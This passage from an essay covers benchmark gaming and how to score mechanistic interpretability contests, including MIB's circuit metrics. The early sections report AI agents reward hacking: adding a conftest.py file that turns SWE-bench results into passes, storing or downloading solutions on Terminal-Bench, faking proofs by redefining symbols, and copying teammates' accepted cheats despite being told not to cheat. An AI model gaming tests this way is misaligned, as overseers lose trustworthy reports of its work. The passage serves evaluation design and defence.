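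Baidu broke a rule, but the same thing can happen with the organisers' permission. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

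To measure the benefit, the team entered one model twice under different names. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap is unsurprising, but a developer who published only the higher rating would have gained four places by luck. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points above its true rating. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097. That gap is weaker evidence of a problem, because one version may really have been better, and choosing the better version is ordinary product development.

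Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. The Arena's operators replied publicly that any developer could ask for tests before release, and that it is not unfair if one developer chooses to submit more versions than another. They also disputed the paper's simulations and its count of open models. Their reply addresses whether the Arena treated companies equally, but the statistical bias would arise even if every developer had the same privilege and used it.

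Singh and colleagues propose that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The Arena could also discard the votes that a developer used to choose a version and rate that version on new votes, so that luck in the first round would give it no advantage in the second.

### Attacking the scoring software

SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programming agents, gives an agent a real bug report and then runs the software project's own tests on the agent's repair. The tests run in the same environment as the agent's files. The evaluator first restores the official test files but leaves any new files the agent has added. An agent that has repaired nothing can therefore add a configuration file, conftest.py, which the testing program loads automatically, and use it to change every result to a pass.

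*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, an AI agent that searches for such weaknesses. BenchJack maps a benchmark's scoring process, scans it for eight classes of flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving the tasks. Someone could therefore fake a result easily, but we can't infer from this how many published results are fake.

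The attempts to repair the benchmarks are perhaps more useful to organisers. A second AI agent patched the benchmarks, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already had features such as strong separation between the agent and the evaluator. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could find no exploits in two of the four, OSWorld and WebArena, though a stronger attacker might. Where the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process, patching was mostly futile, and organisers would need to redesign the benchmark.

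Hiding the questions would not have helped here, because a program that rewrites every result as a pass does so whatever the questions are. Contestants in an interpretability contest also exploited its software, by attacking the part that measured compute use.

Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, relies on inspection and penalties. Its organisers distinguish cheating, in which the people submitting an agent alter the benchmark or give the agent task-specific information, from reward hacking, in which the agent finds a loophole. They remove submissions for cheating, but for reward hacking they score only the affected tasks as zero. The developers of one agent stored encrypted solutions inside its program and later apologised. Another company uploaded the test files with its agent and said this was an accident. A third agent downloaded solutions from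 the internet and put them in its own instructions.

Terminal-Bench now requires a record of the agent's steps for every task it passes, and an AI judge checks these records for signs of reward hacking. The organisers plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their entries before submitting them. This is fair to honest developers, but it also allows a form of adaptive overfitting, in which a dishonest developer uses the judge as a test set and revises an entry until it passes.

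Exploits can also spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code could not pass this test, and the agents were instructed not to cheat on it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a single line in the teams' instructions, which stated that the system would accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. When Vaid gave that line to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

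Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating might be less common in a contest that honest entries can win, since agents here had to either cheat or fail the test.

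Something similar happened when 100 Google DeepMind agents worked on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, and others found its fake proofs in a shared library. The technology site tbreak reports that the exploit helped the group clear its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but had no way to stop it.

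A leaderboard that publishes the code of accepted entries will spread an exploit as efficiently as a good idea. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to repeat the success of ImageNet, where contestants learned a great deal by copying the winners. Organisers who let AI agents compete should probably inspect each entry before other contestants can see it, and if they find a cheat, fix the test as well as reject the entry.

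### When the score is not the goal

None of these defences helps when an entry earns a high score honestly but the score means less than people think. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a language model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data brought limited benefits on other tasks. A developer who did this would have broken no rule, and the model would also do better on a new batch of Arena questions.

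Accidental clues in the data cause the same problem. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems mentions models that exploit such artifacts in its description of Hardt's book. Suppose most X-rays of sick patients in a dataset come from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a mark in the corner. A model that looks for the mark will do well on the public test and equally well on a private test drawn from the same collection. X-rays from a different hospital would reveal that the model relies on the mark, but the organisers would need to have collected some.

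Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which means that a test measures the quality people use it to judge. Validity is easiest to achieve when the answer key comes from outside the contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes the 2024 Nobel Prize shared by John Jumper as the first for research driven by benchmarks. Jumper's field, protein structure prediction, had long tested programs against shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. A program that matched those shapes had done most of what biologists wanted from it. Nobody has such an outside measurement for the circuit behind the Mary and John sentences, so hiding more of those sentences from contestants would not expose a wrong explanation with a high faithfulness score.

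## Which interpretability claims have a known answer

Organisers who lack an outside measurement can build something whose workings they already know. There are five kinds of answer key, listed here roughly from most to least conclusive: a program compiled into a network, a circuit that a network was trained to follow, artificial data with known features, a secret rule for labelling the training data, and a published explanation of an ordinary network. In general, the more completely the organisers know the answer, the less what they build resembles a language model.

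### Networks compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program, without any training, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose two main instructions correspond to the two main types of transformer layer. One instruction changes the value at each position in the text separately, as a multilayer perceptron does. The other selects some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

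One of their programs calculates, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". Given "xacx", it first marks each x, producing 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, producing 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler draws a graph of these steps and lists the values each step can produce. It builds a block of weights for each step from a library of hand-designed parts, then places the blocks in layers so that every step comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the network's activity. The compiled network has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running share.

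An organiser therefore knows which components matter, where the network stores each variable and what algorithm it runs, so all three kinds of claim have a known answer. But the network looks very different from a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and no two features overlap, whereas trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues made some compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses their activations into fewer dimensions. Parts that were idle before compression stay idle after it, so a method that only looked for non-zero weights might do well on these networks and be useless on GPT-2.

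The builder of a hand-made network may not know everything about it. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street in which a network outputs 0 for almost any text. A student named Alex noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 blocks and guessed that the network computed a hash, a function that scrambles text irreversibly. He compared the network's activity with several standard hashes and found that MD5 matched. He then read the target value from the second-to-last layer and tried English words until two of them together produced it.

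Anyone can check a two-word answer at once, so *Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* recommends contests whose answer is a recognisable string. Finding the string does not prove that the solver understood the whole network, though, since Alex identified the function partly by guessing. He also found that the network computed MD5 incorrectly for inputs longer than 32 characters, which its designers had not intended. If the answer key had said only "MD5", an accurate description of the network would have contradicted it.

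### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, use training to get more realistic weights while still fixing the circuit in advance. Their collection has 86 small transformers. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the last it is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They assign each step of the program to a component of a new network, leave some components spare, and train the network with three penalties:

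- **Behaviour.** The network pays a penalty for wrong answers on ordinary inputs.
- **Interchange.** The trainer applies activation patching to an assigned component, using its activity on another input, and makes the same swap in the program. The network pays if the two outputs differ. If the marks for "xacx" are replaced by those for "aaaa", for example, the network should report a share of zero throughout.
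- **Strictness.** The trainer makes the same kind of swap in a spare component, and the network pays if its output is no longer the right answer for the original input.

Earlier researchers used only the first two penalties. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, the spare components still affected the output, so the intended circuit did not fully explain it. With the strictness penalty, they trained each of their main networks until it passed both kinds of swap every time on the validation data. Organisers can then score a circuit-finding method by comparing the connections it proposes with the true ones, without relying on anyone's earlier research.

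The resulting weights are distributed much like those from ordinary training, but each network is tiny and performs a single task. When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the circuit to zero instead of swapping their activity, the output changed. They acknowledge that the circuits in the answer key may therefore be "not entirely true", although many researchers distrust zeroing as a test.

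The InterpBench paper argues that a method which fails on such easy networks will not give faithful results on large language models. This is plausible, but the paper also reports that the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the team had trained them to perfection. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes, so small ones could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. A method might therefore fail on InterpBench because of how its networks were trained, and still work on an ordinary network.

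### Artificial data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without a network altogether. They generate artificial activity from 16,384 known features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. For every sample, a random process switches on an average of 34 features and adds them together:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero when it is off) and b is a constant. The features overlap because there are far more of them than dimensions. Some are common and others rare, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to family trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

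A sparse autoencoder is given only the sums and has to recover the features. The organisers can check whether each unit is active exactly when its matching feature is. They combine precision P (the share of a unit's activations that are correct) and recall R (the share of the feature's occurrences that the unit detects) into F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.974, so the sums contain enough information to score higher.

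Another design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the activity best but was poor at finding the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved and its feature recovery got worse. On a real language model, whose features are unknown, researchers would see only the improvement, so this test gives much firmer evidence of unintentional gaming than a real model could.

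Even when the features are known, researchers have to decide how to score their recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on the same benchmark and ranked Matryoshka last for feature recovery, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first. The two projects used different settings and measures of recovery, and a competition would have to choose between them. Known features also let researchers test the measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one made from the true features. A leaderboard should use only measures that rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones near the bottom.

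Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum test because its features are guaranteed to be linear directions, as sparse autoencoders assume. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so the researchers had to choose both values. The benchmark cannot test causal claims because no network uses its artificial features.

### Why an ordinary network may have no unique answer

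An ordinary network doesn't come with a known program, so organisers would have to base the answer key on the best explanation they could find. This is fair only if no other explanation passes the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted such competing explanations for tiny logic networks.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A program could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The question is which of these methods the network uses.

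The team tried both of the usual ways to find out. The first starts with the location of the computation. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way to interpret the neurons in those circuits as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity, and found 45,543 interpretations, or about 536 per circuit. The second starts with the algorithm. They took two candidate programs and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the programs' variables whenever activity was swapped between inputs. Both programs matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map their variables onto neurons.

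No network had exactly one circuit reading, and larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to about 3,700 by the second.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. Some of the competing explanations could also both be correct, since GPT-2 small has backup heads and may therefore contain two different circuits for one task. But even two incompatible algorithms are enough to leave a competition without a single correct answer to score entries against.

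For language models, the hints are mixed. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic tasks at once, the number of explanations per task fell, with no noticeable further drop after four tasks. This is mildly encouraging, because language models perform an enormous number of tasks. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

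An explanation may not need to be unique, provided that it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. This standard suits competitions well because organisers can score predictions, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know why a model behaved as it did.

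Anyone who wants a single explanation needs stricter tests. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They prefer to require an explanation to cover all of the network's activity, with a justification for anything it leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly adds completeness and minimality to faithfulness as criteria.

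Stricter causal tests also have a loophole. A researcher must choose a function that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, the test becomes uninformative. With such functions, algorithms matched over 80% of intervention results even on untrained networks. Competition rules would have to restrict this function, which requires assuming something about how networks store information. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the formal test is pass or fail, although most explanations are partly right.

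### What to score when the rule and the mechanism differ

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two interpretability challenges. He suspected that interpretability researchers chose problems that suited their methods, so he chose the problems himself. For each challenge he invented a rule, labelled data with it, trained a small network on the labels and published the network without the rule. Entrants had to recover the rule and explain the mechanism. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper credits Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn with solving both.

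In the image challenge, the network sorted handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule compared each digit with one picture. It labeled images 1 if they were very close to the picture or very far from it, and 0 if they were in between. The network had learned much the same rule, with some parts that detected the picture and others that detected its opposite. But Casper had published the picture as a hint, and one person worked out the rule by playing with the network, without any mechanistic interpretability. A judge who marked only the rule would have given that person full credit.

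In the number challenge, a transformer received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. The rule for the correct answer was an arbitrary mixture of powers, square roots and remainders. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argue that nobody could recover this rule from the network because the network had never learned it. The network had mostly memorised which regions of the 113-by-113 grid of inputs had the answer 1, and filled the gaps by interpolation. They reduced the mechanism to two filters over the grid, with the answer 1 wherever both pass.

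They checked this with causal scrubbing, which replaces the network's activity with its activity on other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Performance fell by only about four percentage points. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He thought the solution deserved to win but counted against the hope that networks learn neat programs for people to discover.

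*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* later gave a different account of the same network, arguing that the network colours the grid row by row, using a few building blocks such as "make the right-hand part of this row 0". Four of the 1,024 neurons in one layer reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers.

The two accounts conflict over the attention heads. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn treated changes in attention between inputs as noise. When they fixed all eight heads at their average behaviour, the network gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time. The later author left two heads free and got 98.9%, which is good evidence that those two carry useful information. The author was still not certain of the new explanation, writing that "There's no solution manual for MI", and added that if the earlier explanation was wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to catch it. In a reply,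 evidently his, Casper called the new solution impressive too and offered to give $500 to charity as a similar prize.

The judge was right to score entries on the network's mechanism, but there was no answer key for it, and the judge ended up rewarding two different accounts. Casper's rule provided an objective key, but the network did not contain that rule. Scoring entries by how often they predict the network's answers would have been worse. Casper's rule would have scored higher than the two filters, matching the network on 98.6% of the pairs compared with 91.5%, even though the network does not use it.

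A better score might focus on the roughly 180 pairs where the network departs from the rule. A good account of the mechanism should predict the network's output on many of these pairs, while a formula that restates the rule would fail on all of them. Entrants could run the network and copy its mistakes, so the judge would need each explanation as a short program and would test it on interventions chosen after the deadline. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried something similar by pushing the network's activity in random directions. Their explanation predicted the results of small pushes but soon failed for larger ones, so the competition's rules would also have to specify how far the judge may push.

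### The Bau Lab's monthly puzzles

In *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026), Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, avoids the confusion over hidden rules by telling entrants what each network does, so only the mechanism is unknown. The April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), was to work out how two transformers find the largest number in a list. The May puzzle, *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), used a transformer with 9,600 weights that counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten. Entrants submit a notebook with their reasoning and plots, which a person has to read.

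Enouen found in *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* that the May network counts by dividing its ten symbols into four groups, each with its own attention head in the second layer. Few people would guess this method from the task. One head handles only b, another only f, a third a, d, g and h, and a fourth c, e, i and j. Knocking out one of these heads reduced accuracy to 0% on sequences that contained its symbols and left it at 100% on the rest.

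This explanation makes predictions that a judge could test without an answer key. For instance, if the third head is removed, the network should count about three too few whenever a, d and g appear but h does not. The lab could score entries by such predictions and use the notebooks only for the parts that a reader must judge. The lab trains a new network for each puzzle, so no published solution exists when the puzzle opens.

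### Published explanations and AI agents that remember them

The weakest answer key is an explanation that other researchers have published. Haklay and colleagues used six such explanations to grade an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and it designed experiments to work out what each component did, making about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then decided which of the published descriptions each answer matched.

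The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step. The marking covered only the final answers, so it gave no credit for designing a good experiment. It also did not show whether the agent had discovered an answer or remembered it. Claude and GPT-5 both showed signs of having memorised the indirect-object circuit. For a task about which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running anything. Removing every memorised circuit from the test would not be enough, because a capable model can guess the common patterns.

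To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with scrambled versions of them. Scores on the indirect-object task barely changed until the scrambled part exceeded about 70%, then dropped sharply. An agent that was only reciting from memory would have done equally well with pure noise, so this one did use the evidence. Scores may have stayed nearly flat before the drop because the agent filled the gaps from memory, or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

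Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads and scored each proposed grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 and published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, so the score seems to capture something real. An agent has no answer key to recite, but it could put every head in the right group and still describe each group wrongly.

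Organisers have more reliable answer keys for some narrower questions, because they can plant a behaviour in a network or ask for a number they can compute by running the network.

| Claim | Available ground truth | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| These components matter | The program in a Tracr network or the circuit in an InterpBench network | Whether the method works on a large network with many tasks and backup components |
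| This activity represents this feature | The list of features in SynthSAEBench | Whether ordinary networks store features this way, and whether they use them |
| This activity carries this variable | The variables assigned in Tracr and InterpBench networks | Whether an ordinary network has such a variable at all |
| The network runs this algorithm | The program in a Tracr network | Which algorithm an ordinary network runs when several pass the same tests |
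| The network learned this rule | The organiser's secret labelling rule | Whether the network memorised examples instead |
| This attention head has this role | A published explanation | Whether the explanation is right, and whether the entrant remembered it |
| The network has this hidden behaviour | A behaviour that the organisers planted | Whether behaviours that nobody planted are as easy to find |
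| The network's output has this average | The result of running the network on many inputs | How the network produces its outputs |

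## Scoring circuits in language models

Nobody has a complete answer key for the circuits in an ordinary language model. The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) therefore tests only the most modest kind of claim, that certain components matter, by intervening on the model. A separate track covers causal variables. In 2025 BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on the inner workings of language models, turned the benchmark into a contest with hidden test data and a public leaderboard.

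### Tasks, models and submissions

The circuit track has four kinds of task: the indirect-object task (sentences like the one about Mary and John), addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. The colour questions need no outside knowledge, because the prompt gives the answer ("A box is brown") before asking for it.

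Mueller and colleagues chose four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1, which has 8 billion weights. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the items correctly (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Each task has public training, validation and test sets, and a private test set the same size as the public test set. The private test set has 50 items for the colour questions and 1,000 sentences for the indirect-object task, which use names and objects that never occur in the public data.

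Entrants submit circuits instead of answers. For each model and task, they can upload either nine circuits or one importance score for each connection or component, from which the evaluator builds the nine circuits using the highest-ranked ones. The circuits contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the network's connections. The organisers then run them on the private data. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call for entries, limited teams to two submissions a week. A team that started on the first day could see only about two dozen private scores before the deadline, which leaves little room for adaptive overfitting. Teams could enter for only some of the models and tasks, and most did.

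### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

To test a circuit, the evaluator leaves it unchanged and replaces all activity outside it with activity from a counterfactual input, a similar prompt with a different right answer. For the Mary and John sentence, this might be a version in which Mary gives the apple to John. If the circuit contains the components that matter for the task, the network should still rank "Mary" above "John".

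The measurement m is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the logit of the answer that would be right for the counterfactual. Write N for the full network, C for the circuit and ∅ for an empty circuit, where the evaluator has replaced everything. The faithfulness of the circuit is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

A circuit that scores the same as the empty circuit has f = 0, and one that scores the same as the full network has f = 1. Suppose the full network prefers "Mary" by 4 logits, so m(N) = 4, and the empty circuit prefers "John" by 2, so m(∅) = −2. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2.5 logits has recovered 4.5 of the 6 logits between the empty circuit and the full network, so f = 0.75. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 7 logits has f = 9/6 = 1.5.

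A part of the network can exceed the whole because some components work against the right answer, as Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A circuit that leaves them out will prefer "Mary" more strongly than the network does. Is that a better circuit or a worse one? MIB has a score for each view:

- **CPR**, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
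- **CMD**, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

The evaluator approximates both areas from the nine circuits. In the example, the circuit with f = 1.5 has twice the CPR of the one with f = 0.75. It also has twice the CMD penalty, because its f is 0.5 away from 1 and the other's is 0.25 away. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find a circuit that performs a task well, and CMD to explain the model's whole algorithm, including the parts that push it toward wrong answers. CMD is therefore more relevant to mechanistic interpretability.

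The curve runs from no connections to all of them, so its width is 1. A circuit that copied the network perfectly at every size would therefore have a CPR of 1, and a CPR above 1 means that the circuits overshoot. The contest's best CPR on GPT-2 small was 2.43. With the numbers in the example, that corresponds to an average gap of about 12.6 logits, compared with 4 for the full network.

The entry with that CPR had a CMD of only 0.03 on the same task. This looks impossible, because a set of circuits with an average f of 2.43 must have an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explain that MIB's software ranks connections differently for the two metrics. For CPR, it ranks them by their signed scores, so connections that hurt the right answer come last. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute size, so a strongly harmful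 connection counts as important. A high CPR and a low CMD on the same line of the leaderboard can therefore come from two different sets of circuits.

Both areas also depend mostly on large circuits. Five of the nine circuit sizes are at or below 2% of the connections, but that range covers only 2% of the curve's width, while sizes above 20% cover four-fifths of it. Researchers usually look for small circuits because they hope to understand them, and a circuit containing half the network is too large for that. A method could be much better than its rivals at finding small circuits and gain almost nothing in either score.

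### Three teams and eight methods

The strongest baseline the entrants had to beat was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The direct way to score a connection (an edge) is to patch it alone and rerun the network, so each edge needs a separate run. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the original input and the counterfactual.

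Three teams entered eight methods. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods into ensembles, on the theory that different methods make different errors. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that three gradient-based methods give to each connection. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. The hybrid, their best entry, averages all four sets of scores.

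Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how to build a circuit from them. They noticed that when they recalculated the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of the connections in GPT-2 small were sometimes positive and sometimes negative. They tried three remedies:

1. Bootstrapping draws ten new samples from the training data, with replacement, and scores every connection on each. It keeps only connections whose average is clearly positive or clearly negative.
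2. A positive-negative ratio reserves part of the circuit for helpful connections. With a ratio of 0.6 and room for 100 connections, the method first takes the 60 with the highest positive scores, then fills the other 40 places by absolute size.
3. Integer programming searches for the connected circuit with the highest total score. The standard procedure works backwards from the output and takes the best-looking connection at each step, so it can miss better combinations.

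The integer program was much better than the standard procedure at maximising the total score, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. The team concludes that the scores are probably the weak point. This negative result is useful because other researchers can now focus on improving the scores rather than the method for maximising them.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths from the input to the output. To measure a path's effect, they remove the first component's contribution from the second component's input, rerun the second component, and pass only the resulting change to the third, and so on to the logits. Other routes through the same components stay unchanged. There are too many paths to test them all, so they start at the output and extend only the partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. MIB accepts scores for connections and components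 but not for paths, so they had to give each connection the sum of the scores of the paths that use it.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, path scoring reached a CPR of 2.24, one of the best results. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, a newer model with half a billion weights, it reached 0.35, not much above the 0.28 of random circuits. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search covered too little of Qwen-2.5, which has many more layers. The gap shows why shared tasks are useful, since a paper on GPT-2 small alone would have made the method look excellent.

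### Did anyone beat the baseline?

Arad and colleagues report notable gains but no clear winner. They single out the hybrid ensemble for CPR and the improved edge selection for CMD. The caption of their results table describes every score as private, but the figures for EAP-IG match the public-test figures from the benchmark paper. Mondorf and colleagues give the baseline's private scores from the leaderboard, which are mostly a little better. With those scores, everyone can be compared on the same hidden data, for the three combinations of model and task that all the teams entered:

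| Method | CPR: GPT-2, names | CPR: Qwen, names | CPR: Qwen, colours | CMD: GPT-2, names | CMD: Qwen, names | CMD: Qwen, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG baseline | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

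The hybrid ensemble clearly leads in CPR on GPT-2. In CMD, no entry improved on the baseline by more than 0.01. The edge-selection entry that Arad and colleagues praise for its CMD matches the baseline on the two name tasks and does worse on the colour questions. Nikankin and colleagues give more precise figures for the public test, where their method reduced CMD from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on the name task in GPT-2 but raised it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 in Gemma-2, a Google model. Two members of that team, Arad and Belinkov, were also among the organisers. The results show no sign of favouritism, but a contest with hidden data would be better without this overlap.

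The lack of progress may be partly because there was little room for improvement. On the name task, the baseline already had a CMD of 0.02, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. There is more room on larger models and harder questions. On the ARC challenge questions in Llama-3.1, the baseline's CMD was 0.22, and no team entered a circuit for them.

CPR has no upper limit, so contestants could gain much more on it. Mondorf and colleagues chose the settings for edge pruning by minimising CMD − CPR. A method whose circuits copied the network perfectly would score 0 − 1 = −1, while the hybrid's results on GPT-2 give 0.03 − 2.43 = −2.40. The objective therefore ranks overshooting circuits above perfect ones. This is an innocent form of gaming, since the team broke no rule and described the procedure openly.

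Even the baseline's score is hard to reproduce. Nikankin and colleagues' own version had a CPR of 2.49 on GPT-2 in the public test, compared with 1.85 in the benchmark paper. That difference is larger than the hybrid's lead on the private test. Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published baselines either, and advise readers to treat their public scores with caution.

### The sampling error of 50 questions

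There are also only 50 colour questions, too few to separate similar methods. If the score were a simple percentage of right answers, its standard error would be √(p(1 − p)/50), where p is the true rate. At p = 50%, that is about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either way.

Faithfulness is an average of logit gaps, so its error depends on how much the questions differ. If f has a standard deviation of s across the 50 questions, the standard error is s/√50, or about 0.14s. With s = 0.5, for example, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.14. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 0.03. Testing nine circuit sizes doesn't reduce the error much, because all nine use the same 50 questions.

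On these questions, the hybrid ensemble leads the baseline by 0.04 in CPR. The comparison is somewhat more precise than the margins of error suggest, because both methods are tested on the same questions and a hard question may lower both scores. Even so, the lead would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the per-question difference between the methods were below about 0.14. Scores can also shift substantially between question sets. The parallel and sequential ensembles tied at 0.99 on the public questions, but on the private questions the parallel one fell to 0.79 and the sequential one rose to 1.16.

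The organisers could fix this cheaply, because a program can generate as many questions about brown boxes as anyone wants.

### What replaces the rest of the network

All these scores depend on whether the evaluator replaces the activity of components outside the circuit with zeros, averages or counterfactual activity. Averages favour neither name, but counterfactual activity favours the wrong one, so the circuit has to overcome that effect.

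*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Miller and colleagues, who found that small and seemingly unimportant changes in the method of ablation (replacing components) can greatly change faithfulness scores, so the scores reflect the researcher's choices as much as the circuit. They also compared two ways of deciding what belongs to a circuit. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, while a stricter test keeps only the connections that the discovery method chose. The looser test can score a circuit too highly, because the circuit may rely on connections that the method never identified.

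MIB tests every entrant with the same ablation, but the choice of ablation still favours some methods. Edge attribution patching has a CPR of 1.20 on GPT-2 when it estimates the effect of counterfactual replacements, and 0.29 when it estimates the effect of replacement with averages. Brunello and colleagues entered two versions of their path method. The version that replaces a path's effect with a counterfactual scored 2.24, and the version that removes the effect scored 0.72. They had expected this difference because the evaluator also uses counterfactuals. A method can therefore score much higher by matching the evaluator's procedure, whether or not that procedure is the best way to find out what the network does.

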